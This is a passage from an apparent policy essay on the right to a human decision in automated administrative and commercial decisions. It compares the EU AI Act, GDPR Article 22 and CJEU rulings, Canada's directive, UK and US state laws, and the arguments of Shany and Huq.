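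Limiting the requirement to adverse decisions is more intuitively appealing. Paying a pensioner without consulting a clerk does not wrong her, and Brennan and colleagues would accept automated discretion that clearly benefits the person. But a favourable decision may still give the person too little, as when software awards ten hours of home care a week to a man who needs twenty. It may also harm someone else, such as the neighbour of someone granted planning permission.

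When people compete for something, a decision in one person's favour disadvantages someone else. Moving one patient up a queue, for example, makes another wait longer. *Meaningful human involvement*, from the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO), says that employers who use scoring tools have to involve a human for every candidate, not only for those with high scores, because otherwise the software alone rejects everyone else. An employer who followed the adverse-only limit would make the opposite mistake and have a recruiter read only the low scorers' applications. The recruiter could not tell whether a rejected candidate was better than a shortlisted one without reading both applications.

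Limiting the requirement to decisions that involve discretion fits the earlier arguments best. Tasioulas and Pasquale want somebody to weigh reasons and answer for them, and there is little to weigh when the law sets a fixed fine for each speed. But if a driver says she was rushing a child to hospital, and the law allows an official to excuse her, her case needs judgment and a human should decide it. The limit has to apply case by case, because a type of decision that is normally mechanical can sometimes need judgment. This limit does nothing about harsh rules like the one in the Universal Credit case.

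The case for limiting the requirement to public bodies comes mainly from Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, who see human judgment as part of how citizens govern themselves, which they do through courts and agencies but not through banks. Brand's argument doesn't support this limit, since a bank can owe duties as well as a state can. The limit would still require a human to decide a speeding fine, where a human adds least, but not a private insurer's refusal to pay for an operation. It would also give patients a human decision in a public hospital but not in a private one.

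The most defensible version combines two of these limits. It would require a human to make any decision that settles what an institution owes someone and that takes judgment. Software could still grant claims in full where nobody else loses by it. This version covers the refusal of the disability benefit and the insurer's refusal to pay, as well as triage if a hospital owes its patients treatment in order of need, which seems right. It doesn't cover the fine, the pension or the loan. Requiring a human to decide about loans would need a different justification, such as how much damage a refusal can do, and most existing frameworks rely on reasons of that kind.

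### Supervision under the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on what it is for. High-risk systems include AI in certain products that EU safety law already covers and AI for the uses listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*. The list covers eight areas, and its uses include marking exams, filtering job applications, examining asylum claims and helping judges apply the law.

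Most of the duty falls on the provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. According to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system), or both. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output.

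Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require a human to decide each case, or even to look at it. An agency could let software refuse disability applications and still comply, as long as competent people monitored the system and could intervene. Article 22 of the GDPR might still prohibit the arrangement.

The article is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. They only have to confirm who the person is, not decide what should happen to her. EU or national law can also waive this check as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match could lead to someone losing her liberty.

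The duty does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, but an amendment that came into force six days before that date deferred it to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. For AI in products such as medical devices and machinery, the duty takes effect on 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

When the duty does apply, it will begin well before anyone decides a claim. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of worked examples, classifies a system as high-risk even if it only recommends whether to grant unemployment benefit. It also classifies as high-risk systems that set priorities for home care and a system that flags sickness benefit applications as possible fraud. A human investigates the flagged applications, but the flag itself can delay or suspend the benefit. Under this approach,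 the Home Office's defence of its visa tool would have failed.

Some of the distinctions are narrow. A chatbot that answers a case handler's legal questions about a particular application is high-risk, but one that only supplies facts such as the applicant's age is exempt if the handler reviews them. Software that summarises medical reports is also exempt if the handler reviews the relevant information in the reports before deciding. That condition resembles the Australian ruling in *Tickner*, in which the court faulted a minister for relying on a summary. The distinctions may still change, because the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) were published for comment in May.

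### Canada's four impact levels

Canada's federal rules come closer to a claim-right trigger. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to administrative decisions, meaning decisions under official powers that affect "legal rights, privileges or interests". This covers more than claims, since someone who applies for a discretionary grant has an interest in the money but no claim to it. The senior official in charge of the programme, usually an assistant deputy minister, is responsible for complying with the directive.

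The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* deals with most of the absurd cases. It excludes spam filters by name, along with calculations and plain legal criteria such as a minimum age of 18. It covers any system that replaces or assists human judgment, even one that only summarises a client's file for an officer. It also covers scoring systems whose rules officials devised from their own experience, even though the systems apply those rules mechanically. This is a good answer to the worry that designers exercise discretion that nobody notices later.

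However, the directive does not bind banks, insurers or provincial governments. It does not bind the Canada Revenue Agency either, because of the statute that created the agency, so many decisions about what Canadians owe the state fall outside it.

Whether a decision within the directive's scope needs a human depends on the system's impact level, which departments rate from I (little impact) to IV (very high impact). Under the 2023 version of the directive, software could decide without direct human involvement at levels I and II, but a human had to make the final decision at levels III and IV. The wording proposed in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) kept this division and added that people should be able to override the system at every level and should review its recommendations for accuracy at levels III and IV. The government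 amended the directive in June 2025, according to its *Progress on AI in government*.

A questionnaire determines a system's impact level. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, 65 questions about risk carry up to 169 points, and a system that scores above 50 per cent reaches level III, where a human must make the final decision. Another 41 questions cover precautions such as consultation, data quality and privacy, and a department that earns at least 80 per cent of those points takes 15 per cent off its risk score. With that deduction, a system that scored 90 points, or 53 per cent, drops to about 45 per cent, which is level II, and the department may let the software decide.

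The questionnaire has only one question about the kind of decision being made, worth at most 8 points, compared with 55 points for questions about data. Departments that do not know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score, so ignorance about a risk makes a system look safer. Apart from that rule, the scoring may be a sensible way to manage risk across a government. But if an agency owes an applicant a human decision, as Brand and Susienka believe, it cannot cancel that duty by consulting more widely or protecting the applicant's data better.

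### UNESCO and the Council of Europe

UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in 2021. It is addressed to governments but is not legally binding. It calls for a human to make the final decision when the outcome is irreversible or hard to reverse, or may be a matter of life and death. Emergency triage clearly meets that description, while speeding fines and pension decisions do not. A loan refusal may not meet it either, since the borrower can usually apply elsewhere.

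An emergency brake also makes life-and-death decisions, so this trigger shares one of the claim-right trigger's faults. The Recommendation allows people to cede control to AI in limited contexts. That exception would permit the brake, but a government could also use it to permit many other uses of AI.

*Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) compares countries on indicators that include "Human Oversight and Determination". This indicator covers government policies and initiatives on the subject, so a country could do well on it without anyone having checked who decides its benefit claims.

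The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has an assessment method that starts from rights, as a claim-right trigger does. *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021), written at the Alan Turing Institute, proposed the method in detail, and the Council's committee on AI adopted a version in 2024 as non-binding guidance. Under the proposal, the project teams that design, build or use a system must identify which human rights it could harm, assess how severe the harm might be, plan how to reduce it, and keep monitoring the system once it is running. An initial questionnaire automatically generates a report listing the risks that need further work.

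A risk to someone's rights therefore leads to more analysis and consultation, and to a plan for reducing the harm. The plan might include a human decision-maker, but the team could also choose better data or an easier appeal. This approach is reasonable for anyone who thinks people have a right to good treatment by whatever means, but it does not satisfy Brand, who thinks the absence of a human is itself the fault.

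The earlier primer on the Council's work, *Artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy, and the rule of law*, suggests more definite entitlements. One is a right to human assistance when an AI system deals with members of the public, especially in public services. An agency could respect that right and still let software refuse the disability applicant, as long as a person helped her with her form.

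### American laws on insurance denials

Several American states have written much narrower rules. Khan's (2026) survey of such legislation, *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age?*, describes a law that Washington passed in 2026 requiring a physician to review any algorithmic decision that would deny a healthcare benefit. In terms of the earlier limits, the law applies to adverse decisions on something that a patient may have a claim to. Reviewing a decision need not mean making it afresh. Texas went further in 2025 and, according to Khan, prohibited any use of algorithms to deny healthcare benefits.

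Other measures vary in how much they require. Virginia's 2025 law requires "human involvement" in critical criminal justice decisions, which Khan counts among the most minimal requirements. Kentucky requires human review of public-sector decisions depending on the level of risk or the particular use, somewhat as Canada does. A 2026 Illinois bill would forbid AI to perform nursing assessments or make triage determinations. A California employment bill would require the human reviewer to gather independent evidence about a worker before a decision such as firing. That is close to what Pasquale wants, because a reviewer with independent evidence can form their own reasons.

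Weak versions of the human-review requirement can leave people worse off. Khan reports that under some bills, a business no longer has to disclose its use of AI once a human has reviewed the document. A quick glance by an employee could then deprive a patient of the information she would need to complain.

Reciprocity does not explain why Washington insists on a physician. A plumber is also mortal and could also need an operation, so he would meet Brand's condition and the role-reversal test. But he could not judge whether the operation was necessary, or defend the refusal to the patient's surgeon. Answerability explains the law better, since it requires someone who understands the reasons. Khan also describes interests unrelated to patients' claims. Unions see human review as protection against job losses, and professional associations want their members to be able to overrule the software.

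### What the trigger would add and drop

The next table compares the narrowed claim-right trigger, which covers judgments about what an institution owes someone, with the two most detailed official frameworks. "Supervision" means people must be able to oversee the system but need not decide the case.

| Decision | Narrowed claim-right trigger | EU AI Act | Canada's directive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
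| Fixed speeding fine | No human | No duty | No duty |
| Pension at a fixed age | No human | Supervision, if the software counts as AI | No duty |
| Refusal of a disability benefit | Human decides | Supervision | Human decides at levels III and IV, in federal programmes |
| Emergency triage | Human decides | Supervision | No duty on provincial or private hospitals |
| Refusal of a consumer loan | No human | Supervision | No duty |
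| Refusal of a private health insurance claim | Human decides | No duty | No duty |

The EU's duty does not apply to the speeding fine because Annex III covers only particular law enforcement uses, such as assessing the reliability of evidence or the risk that someone will reoffend, and measuring speed with a camera is not one of them.

The last two rows show the difference most clearly. In the Commission's examples, AI that scores people for consumer credit or a mortgage is high-risk, but AI that decides whether a private health insurance policy covers a claim is not, because the relevant entry in Annex III includes only risk assessment and pricing. The Act therefore requires human oversight of the system that assesses a mortgage applicant, who has no claim to the bank's money, but not of the system that assesses a patient with a contractual claim to payment. A claim-right trigger would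 reverse this, which seems clearly better for the insurance claim. Washington and Texas already protect patients with such claims.

The trigger would also exclude many uses that regulators have good reason to cover. Few job applicants have a claim to the job, so software could filter their applications without a human. The two-person check on facial recognition would no longer be required, because identifying someone does not by itself settle what anyone owes her. The EU covers these uses because mistakes can do serious harm, whether or not the person had a claim to a different result.

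Brand and Nannini's business owner does badly under all three. If her company is the borrower, the AI Act does not help her either, because its entry on credit covers only natural persons. Canada's directive protects businesses, but only in their dealings with federal departments.

The largest addition would be small disputes. Suppose someone buys a phone case for six pounds from an online shop and it cracks within a month. The buyer has a legal claim to a refund if the case was not of satisfactory quality, which takes judgment to decide. The narrowed trigger would require a human to make every decision to refuse such a refund, which none of these frameworks does. An exemption for minor claims would solve the problem, but Brand's argument does not provide one, because refunding six pounds is as much a duty as paying a pension.

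## The right to a human decision in law

A rule requiring a human to make every decision to refuse a refund would give the buyer of a cracked phone case a human decision even if she didn't want one, while an individual right can leave the choice to her. Depending on how lawmakers draft it, such a right lets a person contest a machine's decision before a human, opt out of machine decisions in advance, or rely on a rule that bars machines from making that kind of decision.

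### Contesting, opting out and excluding machines

Suppose a disability agency's software takes a week to decide an application, and an official takes four months. If the applicant has a right to contest the software's decision, she waits only a week when the software approves her. If it refuses her, she can ask an official to review the decision, but she has no money until the official reaches her case. She gets no review at all if she doesn't know about the right or is too ill to use it.

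An applicant with a right to opt out has to choose before she knows the result. If she opts out, an official handles her application from the start, which takes four months even if the software would have approved her within the week. If she only wants the benefit, she is usually better off contesting a refusal. Opting out is more useful to someone who objects to a machine assessing her at all, or who suspects that an official reviewing a refusal will not judge the case independently.

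If the law bars machines from refusing disability benefits, a claimant does not have to ask for a human decision. She has an immunity against refusal by software, but only if courts treat such a refusal as void. If the agency only pays a fine, she may still be without her benefit. She also cannot waive the bar to get a faster answer.

Only excluding machines from making the decision would satisfy Brand, who thinks a machine cannot owe her a duty whether or not she objects to it. Someone who mainly wants officials to answer for their reasons could accept a right to contest decisions, provided people use it.

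### From French law to the GDPR

The right began with a ban in France's 1978 data protection law. Certain decisions about human conduct could not rely solely on automated profiling, as Yuval Shany explains in *From digital rights to international human rights* (2023). The ban extended to court decisions, according to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026). It did not apply to decisions that involved no assessment of behaviour, such as paying a pension at a fixed age, so French legislators had already limited it to decisions that involve something like judgment.

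In 1995 the EU adopted a version of the rule in Article 15 of its Data Protection Directive, which required member states to pass laws granting every person a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. The French law had been written as a restriction on decision-makers rather than as an individual right. Shany reads Article 15 as a right to opt out.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, kept the language of a right in Article 22. It added an explicit right to human intervention and an exception for people who consent. Because the GDPR is a regulation, it binds companies and public bodies directly, and people in every member state can rely on it in court.

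### What counts as a solely automated decision

Article 22 of the GDPR covers a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects on a person or "similarly significantly affects" them. A legal effect changes someone's rights or contractual status, as when, in Rijo's example, a social benefit is refused. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention as examples of similarly significant effects. Article 22 therefore protects borrowers and job applicants whom a rule limited to claim-rights would leave out. The article does not cover most targeted advertising.

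Article 15 of the directive covered only processing meant to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as reliability or conduct. The text of Article 22 has no such limit, though the preamble still mentions evaluating people. Article 22 therefore seems to cover even a speeding fine that software calculates from a fixed scale, and a government that automates such fines needs a law authorising it to do so.

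The word "solely" is harder to apply. The EU's data protection authorities wrote in their 2017 guidelines that human involvement had to be meaningful and "not a token review", as Rijo reports. An official's signature alone therefore does not take a decision outside Article 22, but her review probably does if she studies the file and is free to disagree, even when the score influences her heavily.

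This may be the wrong place to draw the line. In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) pointed out that many discrimination risks are similar for fully and partly automated decisions. People may follow a computer's advice because of automation bias or to reduce their own responsibility. The disability applicant also cannot tell from her letter how long anyone spent on her file, so she may not know whether Article 22 applies to her.

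A further difficulty arises when one company produces a score and another acts on it, as in a case the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) decided in 2023. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, identified in the judgment as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. SCHUFA told OQ her score and outlined how it calculated scores, but it withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its business partners made the actual decisions.

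The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) records that the German court that referred the case saw a gap in the law. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because it had not decided anything, and the lender could not explain the score because it didn't know how SCHUFA had arrived at it.

According to the National Law Review, the CJEU closed the gap by holding that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make or end a contract. The Court relied on the German court's statement that lenders turned down almost everyone with a poor score, according to Verfassungsblog (2023). The German court then had to decide whether national law authorised the scoring. It had already expressed serious doubts, because the German statute regulated only the use of scores.

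The ruling extends Article 22 to cases in which a person takes part. If a bank employee nearly always follows a credit score, the company that supplied the score has made an automated decision, even if the employee typed the refusal. By the same reasoning, a contractor that scored disability applications would be making automated decisions if officials refused almost everyone below its threshold. The ruling does less to get anyone a human decision, because SCHUFA can have an employee check its records about OQ, but that employee cannot grant her a loan.

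### The exceptions and safeguards

Article 22 permits solely automated decisions in three situations:

- the decision is necessary for a contract with the person
- EU or national law authorises it
- the person has explicitly consented

An organisation that relies on a contract or consent to justify an automated decision must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. If a bank lawfully uses software to refuse someone a loan on either basis, that person can still ask for a human to intervene.

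A benefits agency is more likely to rely on a statute, which leaves the applicant in a weaker position. Article 22 lists the right to human intervention only for decisions based on a contract or consent. A statute that authorises automated refusals must provide "suitable measures" to protect people, but Article 22 does not say that these must include human intervention. The preamble says that safeguards should include it in every case, but a preamble only guides interpretation. The right is therefore least certain in public services, even though the argument that citizens should govern themselves applies to public bodies and not to banks.

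The disability applicant has some extra protection because her file contains health data. Software may decide her case only if she has explicitly consented or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest, and both routes require suitable safeguards. Consent means little if refusing it means going without the benefit. A government could plausibly describe paying benefits quickly and correctly as a substantial public interest, so a parliament could probably pass a law to automate these refusals. Children have less protection than the preamble suggests. According to the preamble, such decisions should not concern a child, but Article 22 does not mention children.

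### A right to object or a prohibition

If Article 22 is a prohibition and not only a right to object, an agency must qualify for one of its exceptions before automating any refusals. The wording supports both readings. Article 22 uses the word "right" and is in the GDPR's chapter on individual rights, alongside rights that people have to invoke, such as the right to have data erased. But the exceptions make more sense if automated decisions are otherwise forbidden. If a person's silence were enough to make such a decision lawful, nobody would need to ask for explicit consent. The preamble also says that these decisions "should be allowed" under the three exceptions, which implies that they are not allowed otherwise.

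The data protection authorities' guidelines treat Article 22 as a prohibition. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* still calls the matter uncertain, but its sources on this point are from 2017 and 2018. The CJEU came close to settling the question in the SCHUFA judgment, where it said that Article 22 lays down a prohibition in principle and can be breached without anyone invoking it individually.

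In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for violating the prohibition. Uber's software had temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts when it suspected fraud or when customers gave low ratings, and permanently deactivated some accounts whose ratings stayed low. According to the European Data Protection Board's notice *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the incidents took place between 2018 and 2022 and Uber has since stopped the violations. The investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers. If Article 22 were only a right to object, the authority would also have had to determine which drivers had objected.

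*Automated decisions* (2026), published by the CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case, stresses the complete absence of human intervention. Uber has appealed. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports a spokesperson's statement that the company's policies include human reviews. The appeal may therefore depend partly on what those reviewers did and when. The fine will not repay the drivers for the income they lost, even if Uber loses.

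In November 2025 the European Commission proposed relaxing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, described this as a shift away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The proposal would have let a company call an automated decision necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it.

A draft compromise among member states left out the change to Article 22, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. The German news site netzpolitik.org reports, under the heading *Digitaler Omnibus*, that member states agreed their position on the data part of the package in October 2026. The package has not yet become law, so Article 22 keeps its original wording.

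### Rights to an explanation

A person can hardly contest a decision without knowing the reasons for it. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, but the law firm Arthur Cox notes that the SCHUFA judgment left open how much a company had to disclose.

The CJEU took up that question in 2025, in a case usually called *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract because Dun & Bradstreet, using an automated assessment, had found her credit standing too low. The CJEU's Advocate General, who advises the judges, wrote that the contract would have cost her ten euros a month. The customer asked how Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her, and the dispute over its answer reached the CJEU.

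The explanation must enable the customer to understand and challenge the decision, according to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's press release on the judgment. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data, and handing over a complex formula is not enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to explain how far different data would have changed the result, which resembles the comparisons Lazar recommends. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the material to an authority or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

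The Court asked for the principles that the company actually applied, which seems to rule out explanations that are merely plausible. Metikoš and van Domselaar reached the same conclusion. Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied the ruling in May 2025 and gave another credit agency four weeks to supply a proper explanation.

The customer's right applies only if the decision was automated. But *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe's GDPR* (Douglas, 2025) observes that organisations use such systems to support human decisions as well as to replace them. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers both uses. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from a high-risk system, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person believes harm her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the organisation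 for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

Under Article 86, the disability applicant could find out what the score contributed even if an official had made a genuine decision. She would ask the agency, which might face the same difficulty as OQ's lender if it had bought software it did not understand. Article 86 would not entitle her to have a human decide or reconsider her case. It is binding law, but it covers only high-risk systems. The EU has deferred most of the rules on those systems, so it is doubtful whether anyone can rely on Article 86 yet.

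### The United Kingdom's change of approach

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D from 5 February 2026. Organisations may now generally let software make significant decisions, which Article 22 allowed only under certain exceptions. They must tell people about those decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

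Tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive information such as health data. A disability applicant in Leeds whose file contains doctors' letters therefore keeps protection that a borrower there has lost. The British safeguards also apply to automated decisions that a statute authorises. In that respect, a British claimant has a more definite right to human intervention than Article 22 gives claimants in the EU.

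Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. The Act states this test explicitly, whereas EU regulators had to infer it from the word "solely". Organisations must also consider how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement, so a minister could declare that a certain kind of quick check is enough. Claimants whose files received only that check would then lose the safeguards.

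Much therefore depends on how good the human involvement is. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports growing doubts about it, particularly where reviewers lack training, time or contextual information. The paper also shows that a human decision can be a disadvantage. If a lender withholds its model's uncertain predictions from staff, loan officers decide those cases unaided. Uncertain predictions are more common for groups about whom the lender has little data, so members of those groups would wait longer and depend more on the views of whichever officer they got. This is an argument for letting applicants choose human review rather than having software assign them to it.

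### Shany's case for a new human right

Shany argues that the right to a human decision is on its way to becoming an international human right. Unlike a consumer's digital right, which a legislature can repeal, a human right as Shany defines it belongs to everyone, cannot be taken away, and places duties on states, including to protect people from companies. He thinks the right to a human decision would have to be a new right, because existing rights to privacy or due process do not obviously contain it.

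Shany argues that new human rights usually gain recognition when advocates make a moral case, identify a problem that the right would solve, and gather broad political support. For the moral case, he cites arbitrary and unaccountable decisions, discrimination, and the indignity of being judged without empathy and only on one's "data shadow". For political support, he points to texts from several parts of the world, which differ in what they offer and in whether they are legally binding.

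| Text | What it offers | Legal force |
| --- | --- | --- |
| China's Personal Information Protection Law (2021) | An explanation, and a right to reject a solely automated decision with a significant impact | Binding |
| African Union Convention on Cyber Security and Personal Data Protection (2014) | A right not to be subject to such decisions | Binding since June 2023 on the states that have joined, of which there were 15 that year |
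| Council of Europe's Convention 108+ (2018) | No significant automated decision without considering the person's views | Not in force in December 2023, with 31 of the 38 ratifications it needed |
| US Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights (2022) | Opting out in favour of a human | Not binding |
| EU Declaration on Digital Rights and Principles (2022) | Human supervision of algorithms that affect safety and fundamental rights | Not binding |

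Some American states have also given consumers a version of the right. California's rules on automated decisions, which will bind businesses from January 2027, require them to let consumers opt out. In many cases, a business can offer an appeal to a human reviewer instead.

Shany also cites digital charters from Italy (2015), Portugal (2021) and Spain (2021). He describes all three as non-binding, though Portugal's parliament enacted its charter as a statute. *The right to human decision* adds Canada, the United Arab Emirates and Uruguay to the governments that endorse the right, and estimates that together all these governments have jurisdiction over most of the world's population.

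This is good evidence that the idea is popular, but weaker evidence that governments agree on a right. Convention 108+ requires that the person's views be considered but does not say that a human must consider them, so an agency could argue that its software had taken the applicant's letter into account. The African Union's treaty closely follows the wording of the 1995 directive, which suggests that African governments borrowed the European text rather than reaching the same conclusion independently. Shany himself acknowledges that the right's content is still changing, and that different laws treat it as a ban, an opt-out or an appeal.

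### Whether a declaration creates a right

The American Blueprint placed no legal duty on anyone, so it gave nobody a legal claim. An applicant rejected by software could not have relied on it in court. The federal government later withdrew the opt-out that its 2024 memorandum had included, which would be hard to explain if Americans already had a right that no government could take away.

*Data Justice in Practice* (2022), a guide for software developers, lists a right to choose contact with a human rather than a robot, unless competing legitimate grounds override it. No legislature has enacted that list, and an understaffed agency could easily find a competing ground.

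Non-binding texts can still influence the law. Shany says that the European charters are meant to help judges and officials adapt constitutional rights to new technology, and a court that used them this way could turn a declaration into a legal duty. The right to a clean, healthy and sustainable environment is a precedent in international law. The UN General Assembly recognised it in a 2022 resolution, and the International Court of Justice addressed it in a 2025 advisory opinion. Shany wrote in 2023 that a similar UN resolution could speed up recognition of a right to a human decision.

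Shany's later paper, *The Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill* (2025), is more cautious about progress. It finds that few if any processes have effectively adjusted international human rights law to AI. Many human rights advocates resist new rights because they fear "rights inflation", in which each addition devalues the rest. Shany therefore recommends starting with an informal international AI bill of human rights, which would not bind states. This is a sensible strategy, but it implies that a right to a human decision does not yet exist in general international law. For now, a benefit applicant has an enforceable right to one only if a statute, regulation or treaty in force where she lives provides it.

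### A right to deal with a human

Shany also raises the possibility of a broader right in *A Right to a Human-to-Human Interaction*. This right would apply even when nobody is deciding anything about a person's legal position, such as when a patient wants a human nurse, a pupil wants a human tutor, or a customer wants to speak to a person at a call centre. Some of the reasons for a right to a human decision apply here too. For example, software may be biased in how much help it offers and may not explain why. Shany's main reason is dignity, because people value empathy, humour and friendship in how others treat them, and some people find dealing with a machine dehumanising.

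He builds the proposal on a more modest right that lawmakers have begun to accept, which is to know that one is dealing with an AI system. That knowledge may be of little use to a caller who cannot then ask for a person. The SCHUFA case also supports his proposal, because it shows how hard it can be to separate a decision from other dealings with an algorithm. A tutoring program that gives one pupil easier exercises than another does not change anyone's legal position, but over several years it may affect what both pupils can do.

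Shany accepts that not every preference deserves to be a right, that some people would rather deal with a machine, and that film recommendations are too trivial to be covered. He admits that the proposal does not yet have broad political support. He also limits his argument from dignity to "at least the present transitional phase", in which people still regard human contact as normal, so the argument would weaken if that changed.

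The right would spare the disability applicant from arguing with a chatbot, as Sass's proposal would, but it would be expensive because it would require employing enough nurses, tutors and officials. It could also conflict with other rights. Shany notes in a 2025 paper that people might demand AI as part of their right to the highest attainable standard of health, if it works better than a human. A hospital that could not afford to offer both human diagnosis and more accurate AI diagnosis would have to choose which patients' demands to meet.

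## The case for a right to a better decision instead

Several American legal scholars would replace the right to a human decision with a right to a good one, even if a machine has to make it. They think people who deal with the government should care about the result, whoever or whatever produces it, like a patient who asks for the AI diagnosis because it is more accurate.

Huq makes the most thorough argument for this view in his 2020 article. He considers only government decisions that grant benefits or use coercion and are common enough for software to learn from past cases. Welfare claims, bail and sentencing qualify, but most trials do not.

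### Huq's search for a justification

No jurisdiction has defined the right precisely, so Huq works out what it could mean. It must mean that a person exercises judgment after the software has classified someone. If any human contribution were enough, every machine decision would satisfy the right, because people choose the software's goal, its training data and the facts it considers. Huq asks what could justify requiring human judgment specifically after the classification.

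Accuracy would justify a right to a human decision if people made fewer mistakes than machines. Huq thinks that machine learning often makes fewer, at least on tasks that both can do. In one study he cites, using forecasts could have cut the share of released domestic violence defendants who reoffended from 20 to 10 per cent. He acknowledges that critics doubt whether anyone can predict individual violence. American courts also do not recognise a personal right to a correct decision. They ask whether a procedure keeps errors across all cases to an acceptable level, which is why a criminal trial can be fair and still convict an innocent person.

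Another possible justification for requiring a human decision-maker is that people value taking part in a decision even when doing so does not change the outcome. Huq replies that a few minutes in front of a busy official may be humiliating, since it can mean "having one's flaws aired and evaluated by a powerful stranger", who may also take a dislike to the person. A welfare claimant might reasonably prefer a machine that has no opinion of her. Huq suspects that the demand for a human is "little more than an aesthetic preference", which today's children may not share when they grow up.

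He responds more carefully to the argument that people can correct software's mistakes. The data scientist Cathy O'Neil describes the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost federal housing assistance because an automated background check flagged her by mistake. The error was discovered only because one conscientious official looked into it.

Huq gives several reasons not to generalise from Taylor's case. Reviewers overturn correct decisions as well as wrong ones, so adding reviewers may increase the total number of errors. For example, differences between judges' sentences grew sharply after the US Supreme Court ended the binding force of federal sentencing guidelines in 2005. The people who appeal will not always have the best cases, because people with money and education are more likely to appeal and some of them will have no valid claim. If an official believes a dishonest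 applicant, the money may not reach someone who needs it. Huq would rather correct the data or the software, which helps everyone in Taylor's position, not only those who complain.

He also argues that when the law lists every relevant fact, a person often has nothing useful to add. But a complete list does not help someone whose record is wrong, and in Taylor's case it took a person to notice the error. Fixing the software is the better long-term solution, but it would not have got her housing that month.

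Other arguments for a human decision-maker concern how a government ought to act. One is that it should act only for reasons. Huq replies that officials often give none, for instance when police stop someone in the street or the Supreme Court declines to hear an appeal. The designers of a program do have reasons, which they build into it beforehand.

If a government should treat people as individuals, it matters what kind of evidence it uses. Huq borrows an example about a laptop whose screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time. The owner, who is out, assumes the screen is blue because it usually is. A friend walks past and sees that it is. Both are right, but if the screen had been red, only the friend would have known. Huq concludes that evidence like the friend's matters when a court punishes someone for a past act, because punishment deters people only if it depends on what they did.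 He thinks this gives the individual no grounds for complaint, since deterrence is the state's interest.

That underrates the complaint. If an agency refuses a woman because nine in ten people with her profile do not qualify, it would have refused her whatever her actual condition. She can object to that without caring about deterrence. But Huq is right that this is not an objection to machines as such, since officials can also rely on profiles and software can examine individual evidence.

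Finally, Huq considers the wider effects on society. Requiring a human decision-maker might slow the use of dangerous powers, such as lethal drones, or keep legal rules open to revision. It might also offset some of the power that machine learning gives to governments and large companies. Huq shares these concerns but doubts that individuals deciding separately whether to invoke a right would achieve much. He thinks audits and direct limits on concentrated power would work better.

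### A well-calibrated machine decision

Huq tentatively proposes a different right, enforceable in court, to a well-calibrated machine decision. At a minimum, the software must not rely on flawed training data and must meet the usual standards of its industry. It must also respect due process, privacy and equality, though he leaves the details to later work.

Statisticians use "calibrated" more narrowly, to mean that outcomes given a 10 per cent chance happen about 10 per cent of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Suppose 500 people apply for the disability benefit, and software gives each either an 80 per cent or a 10 per cent chance of meeting the criteria. Doctors then examine everyone thoroughly and establish who qualifies.

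| Applicants | Scored 80% | Of these, qualify | Scored 10% | Of these, qualify |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With a physical impairment | 150 | 120 | 100 | 10 |
| With a mental illness | 50 | 40 | 200 | 20 |
| All | 200 | 160 | 300 | 30 |

These scores are perfectly calibrated, overall and for each group. If the agency pays everyone who scores 80 per cent and refuses everyone who scores 10 per cent, it still wrongly refuses 30 people. Each of them meets the criteria and has a claim to the whole benefit, despite the low score.

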